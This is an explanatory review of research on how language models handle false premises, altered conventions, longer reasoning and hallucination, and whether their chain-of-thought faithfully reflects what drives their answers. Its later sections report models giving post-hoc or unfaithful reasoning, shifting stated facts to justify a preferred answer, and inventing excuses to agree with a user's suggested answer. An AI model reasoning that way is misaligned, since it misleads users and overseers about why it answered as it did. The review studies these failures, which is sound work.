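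Joishy and colleagues tested a simpler remedy. They first asked each model whether a statement in the problem was factually believable, then asked what followed from the premises. The gap between the two kinds of problem fell from 14 points to 7, and overall accuracy rose by 4 points. The benefit disappeared when they put both questions in a single prompt. They suggest that answering separately helps the model keep its knowledge apart from the rules of the exercise.

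### When a convention changes

A prompt can also replace a rule that normally applies. As with mental set, relying on the remembered rule then gives the wrong answer. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested models on 11 tasks of this kind in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, including addition in unusual number bases.

In base 9, which has only the digits 0 to 8, 27 + 62 = 100. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 makes nine, which is 10 in base 9, so the result is 0 with 1 to carry. In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again, which gives 100. In ordinary notation, the two numbers are 2 × 9 + 7 = 25 and 6 × 9 + 2 = 56, and their sum is 81, or 9 × 9, which is 100 in base 9. A model that adds in base 10 gets 89, which is not a valid base-9 number because it contains the digit 9.

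The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on two-digit sums when it reasoned step by step, first without worked examples and then with 16.

| Base | No examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 could name the next number in base 9 in 90% of cases, so it had mostly understood the instruction. Without examples, it did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. This suggests that exposure to a base in the training text mattered more than the base's similarity to base 10, a frequency effect that resembles knowledge overshadowing.

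Wu and colleagues swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops in chess and asked GPT-4 whether short openings were legal. In normal chess, after White advances the king's pawn two squares, the bishop on f1 can move to e2. In the variant, f1 holds a knight, which can't reach e2 in one move. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 87.8% in normal chess to 53.6% in the variant, although it could always say where the pieces now started. Guessing would score 50%. On logic problems, its accuracy fell from 98.8% to 82.7% when the researchers rewrote the premises to contradict common sense.

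A model that answers incorrectly under altered rules of arithmetic may have used the ordinary rules or made a mistake applying the new ones. *MatheMagic* (2025) checks for the first kind of error by counting how often a model's answer would have been right under ordinary arithmetic. Even after seeing examples of the altered rules, Qwen2.5-32B gave the ordinary answer more often than chance would explain, and less capable models did so even more often.

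### Newer models under altered rules

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the 2023 tests on current frontier models. GPT-4's improvement when given examples suggests that two-digit sums in base 9 would now be easy for a model that reasons at length, but nobody has shown whether the other tasks would be too.

More recent results mostly come from other models and tests. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), the scores of two small models trained with rewards for correct answers fell from 74.8% to 41.2% and from 64.2% to 36.0% when the problems used rules that contradict known facts. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that models follow the rules of invented languages more easily when they can reuse familiar words and meanings. When the rules changed spelling, punctuation or word boundaries, some models showed no measurable sign of following them.

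In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested six of the strongest models on a looser version of the problem. They asked 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widely popular. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.62 out of 100, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.11. One recurring fault was drifting from the premise, for instance by returning to real-world assumptions. But the score also covers missing mechanisms, unclear causal links and incomplete explanations, so it is a poor measure of how often models made that error. The judge was GPT-5.4, and its close relation to GPT-5.5 may also have affected the ranking.

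### When is it sensible to rely on belief?

Suppose a user writes that all mushrooms are edible and that the thing growing in the garden is a mushroom, then asks whether it is safe to eat. It follows from the premises that it is edible, but a helpful model should reject the first premise. If the user had asked only whether the argument was valid, the right answer would have been yes.

True beliefs can properly be used to judge an argument's premises. A valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise, so knowing that whales don't walk is a good reason to doubt that all mammals do. But it is a mistake to treat that knowledge as evidence that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. Likewise, a true conclusion doesn't show that the argument for it is valid.

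Training may encourage models to confuse validity with truth. Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture that most valid arguments in the training text also have true premises, so models rarely encounter valid arguments with false ones. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that relying on belief helps a model predict text that is mostly believable, although models may also copy the mistakes of human writers. Neither team tested these explanations by changing the training text.

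In ordinary conversation, a premise that contradicts a known fact is often the user's mistake, and a model that silently accepts it can do harm. This is a weaker defence of the models' errors in the experiments by Joishy, Wu and their colleagues, because they stated in the prompts that the premises or conventions applied. Some altered conventions are also in everyday use. Programmers work in base 16, and Python numbers the items in a list from 0, whereas R and MATLAB start from 1, so someone who asks for help with R code has made no mistake that the model should correct.

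When the user's intention is unclear, a model can address both readings, as with the altered riddles. For the mushroom argument, it can answer that the argument is valid but that its first premise is false and dangerous to believe.

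## Does longer reasoning improve recall or add errors?

Letting a model reason before it answers usually improves its recall, even on questions that require no reasoning. Much longer reasoning adds little, and it leads some models to give more wrong answers because they attempt questions they would otherwise have declined. Reasoning traces that contain a false fact also end in wrong answers more often, but that doesn't prove that the false fact causes the wrong answer.

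### More correct answers within reach

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied three models whose reasoning can be switched on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Each model has the same weights in both modes, so differences in recall can't come from differences in stored knowledge. They tested the models on 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which fills in templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?".

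Their measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. They collected n = 100 answers to each question. If c of them are correct, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is again the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that all k answers are wrong. If 5 of the 100 answers are correct, pass@1 is 5%, pass@10 is 42% and pass@100 is 100%. A model's score is the average over all questions.

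Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k at large k measures whether the model can produce the right answer at all. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets of questions, often by more at high k. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, pass@k nearly doubled at some values of k. Earlier studies of mathematics and programming had usually found gains only at small k, which suggests that reasoning training in those areas mostly made models more likely to give right answers they could already produce.

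Some of the gain at large k could come from luck. A model that gives a different year each time will eventually guess the right one, and reasoning may make its answers more varied. The researchers reduced this risk in EntityQuestions by choosing four question types with many possible answers, but SimpleQA-Verified includes questions about years.

Breaking a question into steps doesn't seem to explain the gains. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one fact, and reasoning helped with these about as much as with the more complex ones. But few questions were complex, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

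### What "Let me think" contributes

One explanation is that a model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so writing more tokens before the answer gives it more chances to find the fact, whatever the tokens are. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced each of Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning traces with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. With this filler, accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

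The model might do better in reasoning mode because its developers trained it more in that mode. To check for this, the researchers also tried a trace with a single "Let me think." The model did consistently better with traces that repeated the phrase, so the length itself helped. On SimpleQA-Verified, though, results improved only up to about 2,048 tokens of filler and then declined.

In one example, the model was asked what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It answered 2019 without reasoning and 2018, the correct year, with reasoning. The reasoning trace contained no useful facts, only a restatement of the question and a plan to search the web. The model also answered 2018 after repeated filler, but it gave a wrong year after a single "Let me think." One example could be chance, especially when the two years are so close.

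With its normal traces, the model correctly answered 27.9% of the questions in SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% in EntityQuestions, excluding 25 and 39 questions respectively. Meaningless text therefore produced most of the improvement for a single answer. Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the gains to the facts in the trace, but this conclusion seems to depend mainly on the results at larger k.

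### Factual priming

The second explanation is factual priming, in which recalling related facts makes the right one easier to recall. The idea comes from a 1975 theory in psychology that thinking of one concept partly activates related concepts in memory.

To test it, the researchers used another model to extract the facts from each trace. They removed anything that repeated the question, and any statement that linked either the correct answer or the model's own answer to the question. They then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash only the remaining facts, in one version in the prompt with reasoning off and in another as the trace. For comparison, they replaced the facts with filler of about the same length.

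The facts helped more than the filler in both versions. On EntityQuestions, using the list as the trace worked as well as full reasoning and took far fewer tokens. The facts still helped more than the filler when the researchers removed every statement that mentioned the correct answer, although the gain was smaller. This is causal evidence because the researchers chose the text the model was given.

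The main example is the question "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?" Without reasoning, the model incorrectly answered Jitari Malla. With reasoning, it listed the ten kings in order and correctly answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers then removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth and gave the model the other facts with reasoning off. It again answered correctly. When given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

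The example may involve more than priming. A list of the first nine kings rules out nine plausible wrong answers and identifies the tenth king's predecessor, so the model could be using the list as evidence rather than benefiting from a general activation of related memories. The experiment shows that the facts help but doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### When a fact in the trace is false

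The clues a model recalls while reasoning can also be false and mislead it, so Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in 100 traces for each question. Gemini 2.5 Flash, this time with web search, judged each extracted fact separately and could decline to give a verdict. The researchers discarded traces with no facts or with facts it couldn't judge. They called a trace clean if all its facts were correct and hallucinated if at least one was false.

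| Questions | Correct answers, clean traces | Correct answers, hallucinated traces |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

The labels may be less reliable than the researchers suggest. They checked 20 by hand, ten of each kind, and found no mistakes. But if 10% of the "false" labels were wrong, a sample of ten would still contain no mistakes about 35% of the time. The checker also had instructions to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence either way, so some true but obscure facts may count as hallucinations.

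A larger problem is that hard questions probably produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. To allow for this, the researchers compared clean and hallucinated traces for the same question. They used questions with at least ten traces of each kind, and dropped those where both kinds were always right or always wrong. They then plotted each remaining question on a graph, with the success rate of its clean traces on the horizontal axis and that of its hallucinated traces on the vertical axis.

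If false facts made no difference, the points would lie around the diagonal, which has a slope of 1. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that traces containing false facts do worse even on the same question.

### Could the slopes come from noise?

Sampling noise alone can produce a slope below 1. The fitting method treats the horizontal values as exact, but each is an estimate from a limited number of traces. When a question's clean traces do unusually well by chance, its hallucinated traces usually don't get the same boost, which flattens the line.

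To see how large the effect could be, suppose false facts do no harm at all and the questions' true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. These rates have a variance of 1/12. With n clean traces per question, the noise adds an average variance of 1/(6n). The expected slope is then

(1/12) / (1/12 + 1/(6n)) = n / (n + 2)

With ten clean traces per question, the minimum allowed, this is 0.83, about the same as the published slopes. With 50, it is 0.96. Many questions probably had more than ten clean traces, so noise may well explain part of the shortfall but not all of it. The real success rates may also be spread differently, which would change these figures.

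The average difference between the two success rates would be a better test of the gap than the slope, because noise doesn't bias it in either direction. Noise does affect the slope, tilting the line around its middle so that hard questions fall slightly above the diagonal and easy ones below it. Harmful facts would instead push most points below the diagonal.

Even if the slopes are accurate, question difficulty seems to explain much of the original gap. If the lines pass close to zero, hallucinated traces succeed about 15% less often than clean ones on the same question. In the table, they succeed 36% less often on SimpleQA-Verified and 55% less often on EntityQuestions.

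The comparison is also observational. As Yu and colleagues point out, the researchers did not insert the false facts, so some other property of the trace could explain the gap. For example, a model might settle on a wrong answer early and then produce false details to support it. Longer traces also contain more facts, so they have more chances to include a false one. To measure the harm directly, researchers would have to change one fact in a trace and keep everything else the same.

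### What happens when a model thinks for longer

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) varied how long 14 models reasoned. For some models, they changed an effort setting or token budget. For others, they added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning. They told most of the models to answer only if sure and otherwise to reply "I don't know". The questions came from SimpleQA and two other collections, including FRAMES, whose questions often combine several facts.

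For most models, longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy, and it often increased the hallucination ratio, the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. On SimpleQA, this ratio rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for GPT-OSS-20B. It fell for two models, Grok-3 mini and a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

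Zhao and colleagues explain both changes mainly by the models' willingness to answer. The hallucination ratio is the product of two quantities:

share of all questions answered wrongly = share attempted × share of attempts that are wrong

Of the new wrong answers GPT-OSS-20B gave on SimpleQA at high effort, 95.0% were to questions it had declined at low effort. When Grok-3 mini stopped giving a wrong answer, it declined instead in 93.1% of cases and answered correctly in the rest. Accuracy barely changed for most models, so the extra answers must have been mostly wrong.

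Some of the declining at low effort was due to the token limit. With a budget of 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes ran out of room and replied that it didn't know. When asked about the size of a bail bond, it declined at 256 tokens and gave a confident wrong figure at 512.

### Knowing more or declining more?

These results don't contradict those of Gekhman and colleagues, who compared reasoning with no reasoning. Zhao and colleagues also made that comparison and found that a few hundred tokens of thinking usually improved accuracy. The table gives their SimpleQA results. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how often a model was wrong when it attempted an answer.

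| Model | Right, thinking off → on | Wrong, off → on | Share of attempts that were wrong, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 55% → 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 85% → 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 70% → 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 62% → 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 95% → 90% |
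| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 92% → 91% |

Only the two GPT-5 models became much more accurate on the questions they answered. Gemini 2.5 Flash got more questions right and more wrong because it attempted far more of them. Qwen3-8B's wrong-answer rate fell by 47 points with no gain in knowledge, although its hallucination ratio alone would suggest a large gain.

Thinking helped more on FRAMES, where GPT-5's accuracy rose from 14.6% to 64.9%. FRAMES questions require a model to combine facts as well as recall them, for example to work out which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died.

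### A limit on what thinking can add

Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why more thinking eventually stops helping. Consider a fact that nobody could infer, such as a stranger's birthday. Let A be the correct answer, M the trained model and R its final reply to a question c. If the model can't consult anything else, its reply can't contain more information about the answer than its weights do:

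I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; M | c)

Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If there are m equally likely answers, a standard result called Fano's inequality turns this into a limit on accuracy:

chance of error ≥ 1 − [I(A; M | c) + log 2] / log m

For a birthday the model never learned, I is 0 and m is 365, so the chance of error is at least 88%, however long the model thinks. (Guessing would in fact be wrong 99.7% of the time, so the bound is loose.)

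The argument is sound, but it covers only facts the model lacks. In the study by Calderon and colleagues, most of the strongest models' failures involved facts that were stored but hard to recall. Thinking can help a model recall such facts, and the theorem can't predict when it will stop helping. The theorem also doesn't explain why a model would attempt more questions after thinking for longer.

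A test with and without a search tool supports the distinction. When GPT-5 mini could search, more thinking raised its accuracy on a set of difficult research questions from 41.2% to 53.0% and lowered its hallucination ratio from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, more thinking used almost 20 times as many reasoning tokens but left accuracy unchanged and raised the hallucination ratio by more than 10 points.

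### Does the model talk itself into an answer?

Zhao and colleagues suggest that long traces can show confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. In one trace, GPT-OSS-20B first wrote that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005". It then mentioned the researcher's CV and a list on a website, neither of which it could consult, and ended up "fairly sure" of 2005. The year was wrong, whereas at low effort the model had declined to answer the question.

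They also report that wrong answers appear earlier in longer traces, measuring position as a share of the trace's length. On SimpleQA, GPT-OSS-20B first mentioned its wrong final answer 45.7% of the way through its traces at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. But its average trace was more than eight times as long at high effort. If traces with wrong answers lengthened by about the same factor, the wrong answer first appeared after about three times as many tokens at high effort as at low effort. The percentages therefore show that the model continued for a long time after first mentioning its wrong answer, not that it reached that answer sooner.

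### Are reasoning models more prone to hallucination?

The effect of training a model to reason also needs to be separated from the effect of giving a finished model more time. *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark about things that don't exist, found higher hallucination rates in reasoning models than in others. But a larger reasoning budget did not raise the rate, and GPT-OSS-20B did better at medium effort than at low. GPT-OSS-20B's results were different in the study by Zhao and colleagues, perhaps because the prompts differ. Many of the model's longer traces also ran past the token limit, which makes the comparison less certain.

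*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, makes it less likely to decline to answer, even when a question is unanswerable. This makes sense if only correct answers are rewarded, since a guess sometimes earns a reward and "I don't know" never does. The survey leaves open whether models with a complete training process hallucinate more.

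How a model is trained to reason seems to affect how well it recalls facts. Yu and colleagues describe a comparison of 12 pairs of models before and after reasoning training. All four pairs whose training combined worked examples with reinforcement learning improved on both sets of factual questions, while all three trained with reinforcement learning alone got worse on one of the sets. The training data and rewards also differed between the pairs, so the results can't be attributed to any one factor. Yu and colleagues also reviewed 58 sources and found none showing, under matched conditions, that a particular change improved reasoning while making a model less factual, so this trade-off is unproven but still possible.

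### Snowballing

A false statement can also lead to more false statements. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, called this snowballing: a model commits to an early mistake and then defends it with claims that it can recognise as false when asked separately. (This is a different team from the one that studied overshadowing.)

"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, about prime numbers, American senators and connecting flights. The models almost always began with "Yes" or "No" and explained afterwards. GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime and gave its factors as 13 and 745, which multiply to 9,685. Asked in a fresh session, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677. In another case, it named John P. Hale as a senator who had attended the University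 of Pennsylvania, but when asked separately, it correctly said he had gone to Bowdoin.

ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims and GPT-4 recognised 87%. These rates may be somewhat too high. For the prime numbers, the right reply to every check was "no", so a model that tends to answer "no" would appear to recognise its mistakes. The check also gives the model a second attempt with an easier question, which is also a weakness of the test by Hu and colleagues.

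The false claim about Hale came after the answer, so it isn't a retrieved-knowledge error. When the researchers asked the models to think step by step, the reasoning came first and errors became much rarer. The models got none of the senator questions wrong, at most 10% of the prime questions and at most 30% of the flight questions. Step-by-step reasoning prevented most of the snowballs in these experiments by preventing most of the initial mistakes, but about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a false claim that it could recognise as false.

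### Later tests of snowballing

These models are now old, and a current model would normally reason before answering such questions. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for snowballing in long factual answers from newer open models. The measure is a relative risk:

RR = P(false | previous claim false) / P(false | previous claim true)

In the Qwen3 family, RR rose from 1.08 in the smallest model tested to 1.71 in the eight-billion-parameter model. To control for topic difficulty, Chakrabarti also looked at only the answers that mixed true and false claims, and the effect remained. This doesn't fully control for difficulty, because one part of a biography can be more obscure than another, and false claims would then cluster without causing each other.

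The paper's abstract misleadingly describes bigger models as less reliable. After a true claim, the next claim was false 74% of the time for the smallest model and 29% for the larger one. The smallest model's RR therefore could not have exceeded 1.35. Multiplying each rate by the model's RR gives the rate of false claims after a false one, which is about 80% for the smallest model and 50% for the larger one. The larger model was more accurate in both situations, but its error rate rose more after a false claim.

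Chakrabarti also adjusted the models' word choices whenever they differed sharply from those of a stronger model. This removed 35% to 74% of the later false claims. But the adjustment used the stronger model's probabilities for each word, so it may have worked partly by supplying better knowledge. The result therefore can't establish that the first false claim caused the next.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) ran a more direct test in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, inserting false statements into the reasoning of nine open reasoning models. They cut off a correct trace partway through, replaced its last step with an invented mathematical fact, and let the model continue from there eight times. One such fact was that you can multiply any two-digit number by 9 by putting a 5 in front of it and subtracting 10.

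In most conditions, at least five of the eight continuations still reached a correct answer on nearly every problem, so a false statement in a trace doesn't necessarily lead to more errors. Larger models recovered more often, and early insertions did more harm than late ones. Recovery often began with a phrase such as "wait" or "let me check", and could make the trace more than three times as long.

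These conditions were favourable, however. von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had already solved, and another model wrote the false statements, which may have made them stand out. A model can also test a claim about multiplication by working through an example, whereas it can check who the tenth king of Nepal was only by recalling something else.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes three ways a model can respond to a false claim inserted into its reasoning on a factual question. In one example, the claim is that the Golgi apparatus, a part of the cell that packages proteins, is the main site of energy production. The model may ignore the claim and continue reasoning about mitochondria, correct it explicitly, or adopt it and give the wrong answer.

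Models sometimes treat their own guesses as facts. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a trace in which DeepSeek-R1 was asked how many times the New York Yankees player with the most walks in 1977 batted that season. The model made an uncertain guess, repeated it, and later treated it as established, although it had found no new evidence. It had started gathering useful facts but dropped them before making the comparison it needed. This is a single case, and nobody has measured how common the pattern is in current models.

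### The newest models

Recent reports from model developers show progress, but also the same tension between answering and declining. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower, though within the margin of error. Zhao and colleagues found much the same pattern when they let older models think for longer.

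Anthropic describes hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a hallucination rate of 4.2%, down from 12.2%, apparently for the earlier Sol model.

A rate like that means little unless we know what share of questions the model declined. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about its earlier Mythos Preview model, describes a multilingual test on which the model answered only 12.1% of the questions wrong but replied "Unsure" to 55.2%. If the rest of its answers were correct, about 27% of the answers it gave were wrong.

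These comparisons are between different models, so they can't isolate the effect of longer reasoning. Developers could show that effect by publishing the shares of right, wrong and declined answers for one model at each of its effort settings.

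## Does the stated fact cause the wrong answer or only justify it?

When a reasoning trace contains a false fact and ends in a wrong answer, the model may have recalled the fact and relied on it, or it may have settled on an answer and then produced the fact to support it. Only the first is a retrieved-knowledge error. Gekhman and colleagues found that traces with a false fact end in correct answers less often, but we would expect that in either case.

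### What should happen if someone corrects the fact?

When a model writes "in basketball every screen is a foul" and concludes that no player would call for one, the false statement comes before the answer whether it caused the answer or only justifies it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out that this order doesn't show that the statement caused the answer. It calls reasoning "post-hoc" if the model generates it after the conclusion is already established.

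Suppose someone stops the trace after the false statement, changes that statement to say that a screen is a legal block, and lets the model continue. If the false fact had misled the model, the model should now accept the sentence. If the model had already chosen "implausible", it should keep that answer and give another reason, perhaps that the player with the ball can't be the one who asks. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) gives the general rule that if a model depends on a step, changing that step should predictably change the output.

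One corrected trace can't settle the matter. The answer may stay wrong because the trace contains other false statements, or because the model rejects the correction. It may also become right by chance. The useful measure is therefore a difference between two continuations from the same point:

effect = P(right answer | fact corrected) − P(right answer | trace left unchanged)

When a false fact misleads a model, its reasoning trace can still be faithful, because the trace includes the fact that produced the answer. Post-hoc reasoning is usually unfaithful, but a model might settle on an answer early and then write down the considerations that actually led to it.

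### A suggested answer

In an early experiment on this question, *Investigating the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Prompts* (Sun and Kok, 2024) added a user's opinion to 300 sentences from the sports plausibility task. The user said they thought the answer was B but were curious to hear the model's view. Accuracy fell from 79.67% to 72.33% for GPT-3.5, from 82% to 81.33% for GPT-4, and from 74.83% to 60.55% for Mistral-7B, a small open model. All three models are now old.

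The drops amount to 22 questions for GPT-3.5 and two for GPT-4, but more answers may have changed. The percentages fit a total of 300 questions, so Sun and Kok apparently added the same suggestion to every question, including those where B was correct.

GPT-4 wrongly called the sentence "Toni Kroos was caught offsides" implausible. It wrote that the sentence might seem plausible because Kroos is a soccer player, but that the proper term is "offside", without the s. The remark about spelling is fair, but it has no bearing on whether a soccer player could be caught offside, so GPT-4 misapplied the fact. It made a similar objection to a sentence in which the quarterback Derek Carr "hit the screen pass", writing that quarterbacks don't "hit" passes.

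These objections look like excuses for agreeing with the user. But the suggestion may instead have prompted GPT-4 to look for faults, and the spelling it found may then have led to its answer. The misapplied fact would then be a real cause of the answer, and the suggestion an earlier one. Deleting the remark about spelling while keeping the suggestion would help separate the two explanations. Sun and Kok didn't try this, and they print only the answers GPT-4 gave with a suggestion, so readers can't check how it would have answered about Kroos without one.

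### Facts that change with the question

Models also change the facts they state when nobody suggests an answer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models comparison questions in both directions. For example, they asked Gemini 1.5 Pro whether *The Great Hunt* is longer than *House of Leaves* and, separately, whether *House of Leaves* is longer. It tended to answer yes to both. It always put *House of Leaves* at about 700 pages, but it put *The Great Hunt* at more than 800 pages in seven of ten answers to the first question and at about 600 in all ten answers to the second.

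The full test had 4,834 such pairs, about books, films, places and people. The researchers chose fairly obscure subjects with similar values and filtered out ambiguous questions. Each model reasoned step by step and answered every question ten times. A pair counted as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to all questions of that type, such as which book is longer, leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
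- The question it answered worse was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

The last condition excludes inconsistencies unrelated to a general preference for yes or no. The table shows how many pairs met all three conditions and the share of those in which the model had changed its facts.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs | Share of those with shifted facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | 51.2% |
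| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | 76.2% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (no instruction training) | 3.25% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | 35.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.09% | 88.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% | 14.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% | 68.3% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% | 91.7% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% | 92.3% |
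| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 64,000 thinking tokens | 0.25% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1,024 thinking tokens | 0.04% | 100% |

Some shares in the last column rest on very few cases, with only two pairs in the last row and seven in the row above it. The rates would probably be lower for better-known subjects. Letting the models answer "N/A" lowered the rate for four of the five tested, for example from 7.42% to 4.76% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but raised it slightly for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

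By contrast, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking gave the same reasoning both times in 93.7% of its unfaithful pairs but failed to reverse its yes-or-no answer. The facts in such a trace neither mislead the model nor support its answer. This resembles what *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) calls a spurious reasoning chain, in which the steps look coherent but have no causal connection to the question or the answer.

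### Did the answer choose the fact?

Arcuschin and colleagues favour the explanation that models lean towards an answer and then justify it, but they concede that they haven't established the direction of causality. The three conditions can't rule out the possibility that a question's wording affects which facts the model recalls, and that those facts then determine the answer. If "Was X released later than Y?" tends to make the model recall a late date for X, its answers will lean towards yes even though it is reasoning honestly from what it recalled.

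In their most revealing case, which involves two Indian films, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking could recall that *Taal* came out in 1999 but apparently could not recall the date of *Puratchikkaaran*. When asked directly for that date with thinking on, it gave 2008, 1987, 1987, 2008–2009 and 2013. It answered yes in all 25 attempts when asked whether *Taal* was the later film, and in 23 of 25 when asked whether *Puratchikkaaran* was.

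The model put *Puratchikkaaran* before 1999 in two of its five direct answers. If it had drawn its dates in the same way for the comparison, *Taal* would have been the later film in roughly 40% of attempts, and the observed 25 out of 25 would be practically impossible. So the comparison question influenced the date the model gave. But the question may have made an early date easier to recall, without the model first settling on "yes".

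Changes of argument are better evidence that the model is justifying an answer, because its reasoning can change while its facts stay the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always answered no when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, correctly reasoning that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no 63% of the time, often arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents, though it could still recall where both places were.

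Across the eight models with enough cases, a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs involved changed arguments without shifted facts. A median of 52% involved only shifted facts, and biased recall could still explain those pairs.

Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for signs of an early decision inside Llama 3.3 70B. They trained probes on its internal values from before it began to reason, to predict how often it would answer yes to each type of question. The best probe explained about 67% of the variation, although they picked it from many combinations of layer and word position. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs* reports a related result in three model families. At the mark after each answer choice, the models record a belief about whether that choice is correct. Justification requires an early lean toward an answer, but a model that starts with one can still change its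 answer when it recalls a relevant fact.

### Cutting a trace short

Researchers can look for where a model settles on its answer by cutting its trace after each sentence and asking for an answer. If further sentences no longer change the answer, the rest of the trace is probably post-hoc. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* used this test and another that added mistakes to traces, and found that models' reliance on their traces varied greatly between tasks.

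If the model had already reached the wrong answer before it wrote the false fact, the written statement came too late to cause the error. The recalled fact could still be the cause, because a model can use a fact internally before writing it down, or without ever writing it down, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with "Texas" in the prompt about Dallas. Cutting or editing the text wouldn't remove such a fact from the model's computation.

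### Changing one step

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) compared editing the text with editing the model's internal values. They gave small Qwen3 models chains of two to six lookups with made-up names. For example, a prompt might state that the neighbour of Blicket is Grunkum and the owner of Grunkum is Tarvo, then ask for the owner of Blicket's neighbour. Replacing "Grunkum" with another name in the reasoning trace should change the answer to the owner that the prompt gives for that name.

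When the researchers changed the name in the text of Qwen3-4B's traces, the model gave the predicted new answer 88.2% of the time. They then left the text unchanged and replaced the internal values at that name with values from a run in which the step named something else. This produced the predicted answer 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for replacements at a random position. They conclude that text edits overstate how much the model relied on its original step, because the model may just follow the new text.

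The gap may also exist because they replaced the values in only one layer at a time, so later words could still draw on the original name through the layers below. The true figure could therefore lie between the two, but even the lower figure means that most of the written steps affected the answer.

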